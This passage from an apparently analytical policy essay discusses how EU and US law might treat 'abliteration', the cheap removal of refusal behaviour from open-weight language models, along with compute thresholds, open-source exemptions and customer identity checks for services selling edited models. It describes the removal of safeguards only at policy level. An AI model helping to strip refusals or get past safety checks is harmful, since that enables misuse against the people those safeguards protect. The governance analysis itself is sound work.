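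On that reading, a regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model increases its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The maker could reply that the edit adds no capability, which the evidence on competence supports. The Commission's FAQ also supports the maker's position, because it ties the exception to computing. A computing threshold measures how much work went into a change, which suits fine-tuning that teaches a model something new, but ablation is unusual in changing a model's behaviour greatly with little work.

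Treating hobbyists as providers might not achieve much anyway. The Act exempts some providers of free, open-source models from certain duties if they meet transparency conditions, and someone with an anonymous account outside the EU could ignore the remaining duties. The rules have more influence on the original developers, who decide what to filter and whether to release the weights.

### The American approach

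The White House published four pages of recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, a commentator's summary (Tree of Woe, 2026), quotes advice to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability". A law that made developers or hosting sites responsible for whatever people do with an altered model would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The recommendations aren't law, but they show what the administration wanted.

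They would leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children, including bans on child sexual abuse material made with AI. These laws apply to the material someone produces, whether they used an abliterated model, a fine-tuned one or an ordinary chatbot. Fraud laws also apply regardless of the model used. This approach doesn't burden people who edit models for fiction or research, but it usually applies only after the harm, and only if the police can find the person responsible, which is harder when no company has a record of the conversation.

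Laws that regulate access could work better on companies than on hobbyists. Abliteration.ai has a known address and paying customers, and a legislature could require it to verify its customers' identities, as many countries require of sellers of other risky products. That would deter casual customers who don't want to give their names, and it might give investigators a record to follow. But a determined individual with a good enough computer could avoid the checks by downloading an edited model and running it at home.
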